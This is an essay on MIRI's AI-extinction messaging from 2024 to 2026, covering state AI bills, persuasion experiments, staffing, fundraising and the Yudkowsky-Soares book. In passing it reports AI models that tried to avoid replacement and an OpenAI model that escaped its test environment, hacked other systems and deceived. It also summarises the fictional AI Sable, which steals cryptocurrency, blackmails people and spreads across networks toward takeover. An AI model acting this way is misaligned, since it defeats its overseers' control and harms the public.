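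He recalled advising the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and about the need for rules "with teeth" to prevent it. By his account, the rules in the first drafts were weak, and the legislature soon removed what force they had. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded from the veto that this advice was dead wrong. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and that diluting it a little more might have saved it.

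Soares concluded that the message had failed. He quoted two Republicans. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance, now vice president, said it would protect established companies from newcomers. Soares thought they treated AI as an ordinary young industry because advocates had talked about it that way. He also thought listeners would be suspicious of people who expected everyone to die but asked only for annual reports.

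The argument about mismatched messages is good, but SB 1047 is an imperfect example of it. Soares wrote that the bill "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports", which leaves out the duty of reasonable care, the liability and the shutdown requirement. Cruz and Vance were talking about regulation in general, so their remarks are weak evidence about this bill. Newsom, who vetoed it, did not treat the danger as imaginary. He asked for empirical evidence, and an open argument about extinction would have been harder to support that way than one about cyberattacks.

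Soares admitted that he and his friend had each interpreted the veto to fit what they already believed, so it could not settle their disagreement. In the comments he said he remembered telling the drafters that candour would make the bill less likely to pass, though he warned that this might be hindsight. He had thought candour would improve the public conversation. He and his friend therefore disagreed partly about what a bill is for. The friend's caution makes sense if the aim is to pass a law, but if a bill can also be useful by making people argue about the right subject, a candid bill that fails may be better than a cautious one that also fails.

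By that standard, Soares thought SB 1047's effect was somewhere between neutral and quite bad. It may have turned prominent politicians in both parties against regulation. He also thought the bill implied that respectable people don't talk about AI killing everyone, and that companies could largely deal with the problem by filing reports.

As evidence that candour works, Soares described a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also cited early praise for his book with Yudkowsky, including strong endorsements from five of the roughly seven national security professionals they had approached. His friend was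 impressed by the endorsements, but said that even if courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023. The critical reader in the comments thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that staff in Washington were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023.

### Differences, cooperation and competition

| | Inside-game advocates | MIRI |
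|---|---|---|
| Goal | Laws that can pass soon and reduce some of the risk | An international halt, with an off-switch as the lesser request |
| Audience | Legislators, governors, and the companies and groups whose support a bill needs | Policymakers, their advisers and the public |
| Message | Sensible safeguards against weapons, cyberattacks and other disasters | Superintelligence would kill everyone, so governments must stop its development |
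| Use of credibility | Protect it by sounding moderate, then use it to win votes | Risk it on the full message |
| What counts as progress | Laws in force, incidents reported, audits completed | Officials who understand the danger and discuss a halt openly |

The two sides can therefore disagree about whether the same event did any good. When Newsom signed SB 53, the Future of Life Institute's statement, *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (Kleinman, 2025), called it "a landmark moment". By MIRI's standard, a signature matters less than whether the people voting for the law understood why AI might kill them. The two sides also see different risks to their credibility. Advocates who compromise fear losing it by sounding strange now, while Soares feared that someone who had spoken to an official only about biological weapons would lose it a year later, when they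 had to go back and explain that everyone was likely to die.

Still, each approach can help the other. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 discussed experiments in which AI models tried to avoid replacement, and it quoted the blunt 2023 statement on extinction, which helped legislative staff explain a modest bill. Reports and audits under the new laws may give MIRI evidence it cannot collect itself. Soares was willing to cooperate where interests overlapped, if people first said what they believed.

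The approaches compete when a weak law becomes the standard for other laws. New York revised its bill partly to match California's, and companies that dislike differing state rules have a reason to want the mildest rules everywhere. President Trump added to this pressure in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported that he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". If Congress adopted something like SB 53 and barred the states from going further, Illinois could lose its audits, and officials might think they had dealt with the problem.

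MIRI's message could also harm advocates who work through compromise. Some investors had already dismissed SB 1047 as a response to science fiction, even though Wiener talked about power grids. Because MIRI openly wants to shut down the industry, opponents can easily describe the next reporting bill as the first step towards a shutdown. But MIRI's message might equally make that bill look like the reasonable alternative.

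## Experiments on radical demands and warnings of extinction

Researchers can partly test whether a demand to shut down an industry helps or harms campaigners who ask for less. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for a radical group's influence on support for its moderate allies. The public may compare the two groups and find the moderates sensible, or it may lump them together and think worse of both. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines judges how radical a group is by whether outsiders see its objectives, rhetoric and tactics as legitimate. By this standard, MIRI's objective and rhetoric are radical, but its tactics of publishing books, giving interviews and meeting officials are ordinary.

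### Radical demands with ordinary tactics

Real movements with extreme demands often use extreme tactics too, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem by using invented groups in two online experiments.

In the first experiment, 1,116 people, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents, read about two animal rights groups. Some participants read that the first group wanted better conditions on factory farms, and others that it wanted a complete end to eating and using animals. The group's tactics also varied. Some participants read that its members held peaceful marches and teach-ins, and others that they blocked traffic, threw animal blood over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone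 then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty on farms.

The second experiment was preregistered, had 1,656 participants and concerned the climate movement. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Participants' average support for the second, moderate group was as follows:

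| What participants had read about the first group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

MIRI belongs in the third row. Overall, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.24 points in the first experiment and 3.8 in the second, both small effects of about a seventh of a standard deviation. A radical demand had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. A rough calculation from the climate results puts its true effect between a two-point loss and a three-point gain, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely.

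Radical demands did reduce support for the group making them. In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand and radical tactics each lowered the group's support by between one and two points out of seven, and both also lowered it in the climate experiment. If these results carry over to AI, MIRI's demand makes MIRI less popular without much helping or hurting the people who wrote California's bills.

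These results may not carry over outside the experiments. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which probably sharpened the contrast between them. Nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were really the same, as an industry lobbyist might when a reporting bill comes up for a vote. Simpson and colleagues thought that opponents who persuaded people of this could weaken the benefit to moderates or even turn it into harm.

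Later work has mostly examined tactics. For *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave fake newspaper articles about protests to 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. The radicals increased support for the moderates in the British experiment, but in the American one they only lost support themselves. Studies of how extreme protest affects the cause as a whole have had conflicting results. Stanford Graduate School of Business reported six experiments in which extreme protest made people identify less with causes such as animal rights. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), extreme climate protests reduced support for the protesters but made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* bases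 the conclusion in its title on preliminary results on how British adults reacted to real news articles.

These findings apply more directly to groups such as Stop AI than to MIRI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* described how OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat, allegedly from a senior figure in Stop AI. The group condemned violence. If the public came to associate the movement with such incidents, MIRI might look moderate by comparison. But the moderate groups in Simpson and colleagues' experiments had moderate demands as well as peaceful tactics, so it is unclear whether a group that wants to close an industry would benefit in the same way.

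### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often say that warnings like MIRI's distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about existential risk, all about present harms or all about AI's benefits. A control group read none.

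The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about present harms. The main exception was the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, this result just missed the usual threshold for significance, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

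This is good evidence that frightening a person about extinction doesn't make that person care less about bias, but it cannot show what happens to institutions. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, funding, expertise and regulators' attention could still shift, because an agency with ten inspectors has to choose what they inspect even if its director is concerned about every risk.

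The experiments were less encouraging for MIRI in another way, because participants thought AI much more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, even when they had just read about extinction. The researchers also asked some participants about signing a petition and about AI policy, which are closer to what MIRI wants to change, but the article's main text reports results only for beliefs about AI's effects.

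### How far an argument moves people

Five headlines convey little of MIRI's case. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander tested much longer texts, giving about 3,000 of his readers one of five essays according to the last digit of their birth date. Four essays were about the risks of AI, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether the universe is a simulation. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. All four AI essays did better than the placebo, with no significant differences among them, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. But the participants were fans of a blog that often discussed the subject, and a third of them did not return for the second survey.

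The public's response was less clear. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or a substantial loss of human power, showed them one short argument, and asked again. In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the rest did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

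The researchers also wrote a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control. Arguments about dangerous new agents, the kind MIRI makes, ranked lower. The appeal to expert opinion did worst. One reader plausibly suggested that this was because it mentioned experts who gave extinction a 5% chance, and many participants had started with a higher estimate.

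MIRI has publicised a more favourable result. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of anonymous surveys that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

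The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them. Ten people are too few to establish anything about experts, but the pattern is worth checking in a larger group because MIRI hopes to convince the advisers whom officials consult.

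The same people gave higher answers after the event than before it, but without a control group, the surveys cannot show how much of the rise came from Soares's argument. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after an hour with a plainly worried speaker. Others may have thought harder about the question the second time. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the true rise was smaller. The organisers could have dealt with much of this by randomly sending half of the volunteers to a talk on another subject and giving both halves the same surveys.

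The audience was also unusual, since people who attend an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are already interested in the subject. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Nobody asked them whether governments should halt AI development.

### Extinction compared with other arguments

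A campaign also has to choose which argument to lead with. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children also did well. Extinction was the lowest-ranked theme overall and the lowest or second-lowest in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

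This method forces people to choose, so it ranks messages well but doesn't measure how persuasive each one is in absolute terms. A message could come last and still convince many people. The researchers asked which messages would make people likely to take action, such as signing a petition, but did not record whether anyone acted. The result is still a problem for MIRI if it needs large numbers of voters to pressure their representatives. Arguments about jobs might motivate more of those voters, but as MIRI's critics and defenders had already found in 2024, such arguments do not obviously lead to a halt.

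MIRI has since moved a little in this direction. In 2026 it started AI StopWatch, a daily news channel that also covers jobs, robots and privacy, hoping to make readers who aren't worried about extinction more willing to listen. With this channel, MIRI accepts that extinction may be a poor place to begin, though it hasn't softened its conclusion.

Focus groups held in July and August 2026 suggest that the evidence behind a warning also matters. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how groups of conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages, which they rated by turning a dial as they listened. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found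 a similar divide in national opinion, with concern rising since 2023 among liberals and staying flat among conservatives.

For the second round, the researchers replaced the company heads' warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like fearmongering in the first round now seemed plausible to them. The researchers had also changed other parts of the script, and they published no sample size or scores, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the incident. Still, the result counts somewhat against Duleba's decision to leave frightening demonstrations to others, since a real example seems to have persuaded participants when warnings from powerful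 people had not.

Engagious also found in the first round that people supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. One policy would require companies to have a "kill switch" for crises, which resembles a small part of MIRI's off-switch. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if America did, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. Duleba had written that policymakers would adopt strict enough rules only if they understood that superintelligence would kill everyone. Ordinary people, at least, supported safeguards without needing to believe this, but nobody asked them whether they would support a halt.

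### Fear and something to do about it

Psychologists who study fear appeals, often in health campaigns, distinguish between how serious a threat seems and whether people think they can do anything about it. According to one influential theory, frightened people try to reduce the danger if they see an effective response. If they don't see one, they try to reduce their fear instead, perhaps by denying the threat or avoiding the subject. A poster about lung cancer should therefore work better if it includes the phone number of a service that helps people quit smoking.

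Trippenbach and colleagues thought that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would set off this kind of defensiveness, because people avoid reminders of their own death. This is reasonable, but their ranking of messages did not test it. The extinction message could have come last because people found it boring, unbelievable or too frightening. To find out, researchers would have to measure fear and offer a randomly chosen group of participants an action to take.

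MIRI's message is awkward from this point of view because an individual can do so little about superintelligence, whereas a smoker can stop smoking. In 2026 MIRI asked its readers to tell their political representatives that they supported a halt. That gives people something to do, but they also have to believe that it might work, and Duleba's remark that MIRI's staff "mostly just expect to die" would not help. An official who could put a treaty on a government's agenda has more reason than an ordinary citizen to feel that acting is worthwhile.

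### How the results bear on MIRI's plan

The experiments bear mainly on the second and third of the five steps in MIRI's 2024 strategy.

| Step | Bearing of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Candid material reaches officials, advisers and the public | Untested, because participants either received the material from researchers or had chosen to attend |
| They come to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone | Supported for small changes in belief, but average shifts were far too small to turn an estimate of 5% into 90% |
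| Their belief creates the will for drastic laws | Weakened for milder safeguards, which people supported without this belief, and untested for a halt |
| The major powers agree to a halt | Almost untested |
| Researchers use the extra time to make AI safe | Outside the scope of experiments on persuasion |

The fourth step is almost untested, but *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes one relevant experiment. Some participants first read a scenario in which their national security advisers saw a plausible existential threat and recommended a military strike, which 38% of them authorised. This group put the chance of the United States and China firmly pausing AI development within a hundred years at 19%, compared with 13% in the control group. They were predicting an agreement, not saying whether they wanted one.

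Legislators also differ from most of these participants in that they hear from the other side and vote months later. In its first round of polling, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk while seven raised them. The Harvard audience also heard objections and still became more worried, but Soares was there to answer them. A legislator who has met with MIRI may later hear objections from an AI company's lobbyist, with nobody from MIRI there to answer them.

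Researchers could test this more directly by randomly sending each legislative office a briefing about either extinction or cyberattacks. They could then record which offices agreed to a meeting and what their members later said in public.

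## Hiring a communications staff, 2024 to 2026

MIRI began 2024 with too few people to run experiments like these or carry out most of the strategy Duleba was about to publish. Its communications team was Duleba, who had gone full-time in September 2023, and Rob Bensinger, who had done the work largely alone since 2014. By March 2026 the team had thirteen people. Its members were frank about why it published much less in its first year than they had hoped.

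### Finding the writers

Duleba hired three people in the first months of 2024. Harlan Stewart joined in February as a generalist and introduced himself as the newsletter's new editor in *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024). Joe Rogero and Mitchell Howe joined as writers in late April. Howe is the former English teacher who signed *Communications in Hard Mode* as Mitch.

In May, Duleba told a reader that hiring had been "extremely labor-intensive". She required the first few hires to write very well, use only valid arguments and share MIRI's view of AI, and people with all three qualities were much harder to find than people with one or two. Once the team was larger, she hoped to hire good, careful writers and teach them MIRI's view, which she thought would be easier than teaching great writing to people who already agreed.

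Howe almost ignored the advertisement, though he had the combination she wanted. He had taught for nineteen years, and before that he had given money and time to MIRI's predecessor organisation.

Hiring only people who agree leaves few candidates. It also means that writers who accepted the argument years ago may not notice where newcomers, the main audience for MIRI's new material, stop following it.

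Late in 2024, Duleba, who had designed the strategy, stopped managing the team so that she could work with Yudkowsky. She had led the enlarged team for only about eight months. Duncan Sabien, who already worked at MIRI, took over some of her duties.

The team stayed small through 2025 and worked mainly on launching Soares and Yudkowsky's book. In December MIRI (2025) counted roughly seven full-time communications staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky. That month it advertised for two to eight more people, at salaries mostly between $80,000 and $160,000. In March 2026 MIRI announced that the team had grown from five people to thirteen, so it had apparently hired as many as it had hoped to. This count probably leaves out Soares and Yudkowsky, since it starts at five rather than seven.

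### Why so little appeared in 2024

In *Communications in Hard Mode*, Howe attributed the team's low output mainly to its standards, and listed seven of them. Writers should speak plainly even if it makes them seem somewhat less respectable, and sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants. They should say only what they believe and label their guesses as guesses. They should remove any argument they know to be weak, and ask for what they think is necessary without bargaining. The standards also forbid plans that depend on a long chain of reactions, language meant to win applause, and anything that sounds partisan.

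Most of these rules are easy to follow one at a time, but they can conflict when the reader has never thought about AI. An analogy may hold that reader's attention but leave a gap in the argument, and the qualifications needed to close the gap may lose the reader. Howe was used to being the most careful thinker in the room and had to adjust to working in "an actually careful room". He admitted that the team set standards so high that it struggled to meet them.

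Howe gave another reason in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. Everyone at MIRI agreed about the danger and the need for a halt, but he was surprised by how much they disagreed about their audiences and about how their work would lead to a halt. The senior staff had spent years arguing with clever people, mostly from their own circle, and knew many ways such people could misunderstand MIRI. The new writers had experience explaining hard subjects to ordinary audiences. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work.

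By spring Duleba had concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to finishing anything. The staff resolved part of it by talking, especially at a retreat in August, and tried to test the rest. Rogero experimented with services that quickly test messages on the public. Duleba wrote down her colleagues' beliefs about how people react to the argument, then checked them in long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI. This work produced some new hypotheses, and Howe wrote that the team had much more testing to do. At the end of 2025 MIRI was still hoping to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication worked.

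MIRI had planned to launch its new website in 2024, but the site did not open until early 2025. MIRI had difficulties with web developers and changed its strategy partway through. The biggest problem was writing the text. Howe described "many false starts" as the writers tried to be approachable without giving up MIRI's precision.

### *The Problem* as a test of the standards

*The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the argument that AI threatens human extinction, was the main text on the new site. Bensinger wrote most of it, with large contributions from Howe. A colleague edited it, Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed it, and Duleba oversaw the project. MIRI put it on the site in February 2025 and posted it on LessWrong that August.

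Much of the essay follows Howe's rules. It states flatly that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, but also gives a probability and acknowledges how little MIRI knows about timing. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. The essay calls for a worldwide ban and presents the off-switch as the most urgent step towards one. MIRI admits that it hopes the off-switch will attract wider support, since governments could also use it in smaller emergencies, such as a flood of automated misinformation during an epidemic.

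The essay is also approachable in places. Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligence would keep humans around to trade with, because even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with someone weaker. MIRI replies that after people invented the car, they stopped trading with horses and turned the surplus ones into glue.

But one passage broke the rules by claiming that as soon as AI can do something at all, "or very soon afterwards", it vastly outstrips any human at it. A reader on LessWrong asked for a citation and listed apparent counterexamples, including chess, essay writing and computer programming. Someone who defended the essay's general point conceded that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic", and estimated that chess programs took about forty years to go from roughly human level to far better than humans, and Go programs about eight.

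The defender suggested saying instead that people usually can no longer compete within a handful of years after AI becomes competitive with professionals. Another critic, who put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%, thought this more accurate sentence would complicate MIRI's whole case. If AI stays close to the human level for several years, the danger will be more obvious to everyone, and researchers will be able to study how such systems go wrong and use them to work on alignment. One critic thought three years of this would make a takeover about a third as likely.

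The essay's editor answered that the speed of the transition was not among the main objections of the readers MIRI had in mind, and that most of the essay's points held whether it was fast or slow. Another reply compared AI to a dragon that people raise from infancy. They learn about baby dragons, but the dragon will eventually be strong enough to burn down the city. By then their predictions about how an adult behaves must be right, whether it took a day or ten years to grow up.

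The dragon is a good answer to anyone who thinks slow progress removes the danger, but the sentence was still false about chess, and it concerned the point on which many other safety researchers disagree with MIRI. The defender saw some use in strong wording, because many readers would skim a milder version. That may be true, but the rules did not allow weak arguments to get attention.

The mistake is also evidence against the slow process that produced the essay. Two writers, an editor, two senior reviewers and a manager had worked on the text, yet it took an outside reader to get the exaggeration acknowledged. Publishing sooner and correcting errors in public might have worked at least as well. In a recap written soon after the website opened, Howe promised something like this for 2025, saying the team planned to publish promptly even if it was not fully satisfied with the wording. The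 job advertisement that December went further and described the team's approach as "move fast and make things".

### Duleba's signs of success and failure

In her May 2024 reply to the reader, Duleba listed what she hoped to see by the end of the year and what would count as failure. The list is specific enough to compare with what happened, though she warned that these were not precise targets, because she thought people were more likely to finish big projects if they did not announce deadlines.

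| Success | Failure | End of 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New staff can write for MIRI without important errors, so work no longer waits for a few key people | Work still waits for them | Partly met: Howe published under his own name, but large projects depended on senior staff | Mostly met: staff writers publish every day, though MIRI's leaders still endorse some statements on its behalf |
| Good material appears much faster | Nothing appears | Not met, although the newsletter and some posts appeared | Met for speed |
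| MIRI accepts many more press requests | It still has to refuse good ones | Unclear, because there were fewer requests | Probably met, with frequent interviews and an opinion article in The Hill, but the number of refusals is unknown |
| MIRI is better placed to join debates about current events | None given | Partly met, mainly on the social network X | Met |
| The new website has a strong and growing audience | It is worse than the old one or has no visitors | Not met, because it had not opened | Unknown |
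| People in MIRI's network report that its material helped them in policy discussions | None given | No public evidence | Met in part, by MIRI's own account |
| None given | The book is stuck | Avoided | Avoided |

By these standards 2024 was a poor year, though not a complete failure. Howe wrote that MIRI had known from the start that 2024 would be a year for building capacity. In May, when she already had her three new hires, Duleba had asked for more than capacity building.

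MIRI did much better by 2026, but the evidence is thin for what Duleba had called probably the most important sign, reports from policy discussions. MIRI wrote in a December 2025 appeal for donations that it had heard directly from several members of Congress who found the book valuable, and from people in government and at think tanks who praised its governance papers. It added that nobody yet knew how far this would lead to action.

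### Paying for it

MIRI could afford a slow first year because it had savings. Large donations in 2020 and 2021 meant it had not needed a fundraiser since 2019, while it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year. It planned to hold one in 2024 but cancelled it after spending less than expected and doing well on its investments. MIRI projected that it would spend $5.6 million that year and finish with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

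The announcement asked for donations anyway, partly to find out who would support the new strategy. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found it strange that a review of the year said so little about what MIRI had done. A member of the communications team agreed that details were scarce and said much of the year's energy had gone into "revving up". The team member thought it reasonable for donors to wait. When MIRI made a full appeal a year later, another reader asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years.

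MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025. Its central estimate for 2026 was $8 million, with more than $10 million possible if it grew quickly. Of the $8 million, $3.2 million was for outreach, which includes most of the communications work, with $2 million going to staff and $1.2 million to projects. The governance researchers came mostly under a separate research budget of $2.3 million. MIRI did not expect the book to help fund this spending, because producing and promoting it had cost far more than it earned.

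The December 2025 appeal sought $6 million, enough to restore two years of reserves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, offered to match the first $1.6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, more than two-thirds of it on or after 25 December. Matching brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57% of the goal. MIRI still called the appeal its largest fundraiser ever. The 195 new donors gave 38% of the direct donations. The new strategy had therefore attracted new supporters, but direct donations covered only about a quarter of MIRI's spending that year.

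Two much larger gifts then ended the shortage. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to meet the fundraiser's goal, and soon after, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI said the fundraiser and these gifts had together roughly tripled its reserves, and that it could now hire with much more confidence.

Moskovitz's gift was large even by MIRI's standards. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits Open Philanthropy, the foundation Moskovitz and his wife had long financed, with $15.9 million in total. Vitalik Buterin, who helped create the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is second with $5.4 million. The two gifts of early 2026 made up nearly four-fifths of the $16.3 million MIRI raised that winter. That money and the $10 million MIRI had expected to have left at the end of 2025 would cover a little over three years of its new budget. MIRI relied on two donors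 for about half of this combined sum.

### The search for another spokesperson

In 2024, MIRI did not find the new spokesperson Duleba wanted. Howe called the role "especially tough" to fill, and the three interviews and panels he highlighted from that year all featured Yudkowsky. A spokesperson needs the same three qualities as MIRI's writers and also has to think quickly on live television, where no colleague can check an answer before it airs.

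During the book's launch in 2025, Soares appeared alongside Yudkowsky on many programmes. He, Bourgon and MIRI's governance researchers also did most of the talking to policymakers. That December, MIRI wrote that it wanted more spokespeople and more free time for its already effective ones. None of the seven roles in its job advertisement was for a spokesperson, though in an aside MIRI invited any "national media figure" worth $500,000 a year to get in touch.

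By the middle of 2026, Soares had become MIRI's most visible representative. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a review of the previous few months, listed two long interviews with him, his talk at Harvard, a business conference and a debate chaired by the astronomer Neil deGrasse Tyson. Bourgon had appeared on Fox News and at Yale, where he was due to debate Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, but travel delays kept Ball away. The media highlights did not mention Yudkowsky. In October, Soares was also the expert in International Business Times UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026).

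MIRI had become less dependent on Yudkowsky without finding the outside spokesperson Duleba had imagined. This solved only part of her problem, because she had worried about Yudkowsky's limited time as well as his prominence. Bourgon and Soares had other duties too, since Bourgon ran the organisation and Soares was its president. A few others had begun to share the work, including Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who explained on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours why he expected superintelligent systems to be misaligned.

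## The book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Soares and Yudkowsky spent much of 2025 preparing and promoting the book at the centre of MIRI's communications work. That July, MIRI's newsletter called it the institute's "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public about AI". Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the United States on 16 September. MIRI's launch announcement, *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025), mentions 18 months of mostly unseen work, so the project began at about the same time as Duleba's strategy.

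The result is close to what she had planned. The book has 256 pages and assumes no technical background, and a long online supplement answers objections that did not fit in it. Readers can send in further questions. The book's website also has a draft treaty.

One page of the supplement, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, defends the book's title. In it, Soares repeats much of his case for courage and adds that campaigners may not have many years to work up from familiar worries to superintelligence. He concedes that the issues overlap a little and that pointing this out could win support. He also says that he and Yudkowsky claim no expertise in politics.

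### The title claim and its two conditions

The title shortens a sentence that MIRI quoted in its December 2025 appeal for donations. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. They add that they are not exaggerating.

The condition about techniques rests on the idea that AI is "grown, not crafted". Engineers write the training program, but the training sets the hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what a large model does. Researchers understand only a small part of what those numbers do. A programmer can edit the line of code that rounds numbers in a spreadsheet, but there is no such line for making a language model care about people. Developers can reward behaviour that looks caring, but they can't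 check that the model has acquired the right goal.

The condition about understanding matters because developers can't rehearse the situation they most need to get right. As MIRI had argued before, developers would get no second attempt with an AI strong enough to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. Engineers can still land probes on Mars because they can use physics to predict much of how a machine tested on Earth will behave there. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have no comparable theory and are more like alchemists than chemists.

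Researchers argued about this step in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One accepted that mistakes are survivable at one stage and fatal at the next, but doubted that this alone makes the lessons of the earlier stage unreliable, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. But an Australian socket would give an American kettle nearly twice the voltage it was made for, and manufacturers can prevent the damage only because they know that voltage matters. The disagreement therefore depends on whether researchers understand AI well enough to know which differences matter.

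The two conditions also explain why the authors want a halt and not a permanent ban. Their claim might not apply to AI built by a different method, or by the present method with a far better theory of how it works. But the phrase "anything remotely like" is vague. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence in 2030, after some advances in interpreting a model's weights, and nobody dies. The authors could say that the company's understanding was no longer like today's, while their critics could say that the book was wrong. To prevent that argument, the authors would have to specify beforehand how much progress would put a project outside their claim.

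The book's claim leaves less room for doubt than *The Problem*, which MIRI wrote separately. The equivalent sentence there gives much the same conditions but calls human extinction "the expected outcome". In *Book Review*, a sympathetic LessWrong reviewer agreed with the book's title except that it needed "probably" before "dies". The warning would be almost as strong with that word, since few people would accept a risk that would probably kill them.

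### The story of Sable

The middle part of the book tells the story of a fictional AI model called Sable. Its makers assign it a large set of mathematical problems. It reasons in strings of numbers instead of English and develops peculiarities that nobody notices. After the company releases it, it moves through the networks of other firms. To pay for more chips, it steals cryptocurrency and blackmails people with stolen data. Later, a pandemic spreads around the world in several waves.

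The authors don't present the Sable story as a forecast. In a German review, *Maschine gegen Mensch*, Linß (2026) pointed out that they do not claim to know when or exactly how a real AI would turn against people. She still found that they explained their fear plausibly, and she thought Sable was disturbingly close to reality. The story gives readers something to picture. MIRI had otherwise decided to leave that to other groups, choosing not to build demonstrations of dangerous AI itself.

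The book's Sable scenario was also easy for others to adapt. The video channel AI in Context retold it in a 40-minute film that also covered the book's main arguments. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the producers simplified the plot and made Sable more like existing systems. They thought some of its abilities, including reasoning in numbers, went beyond the most powerful models of the time but could plausibly exist within a few years.

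### What MIRI learned from asking for endorsements

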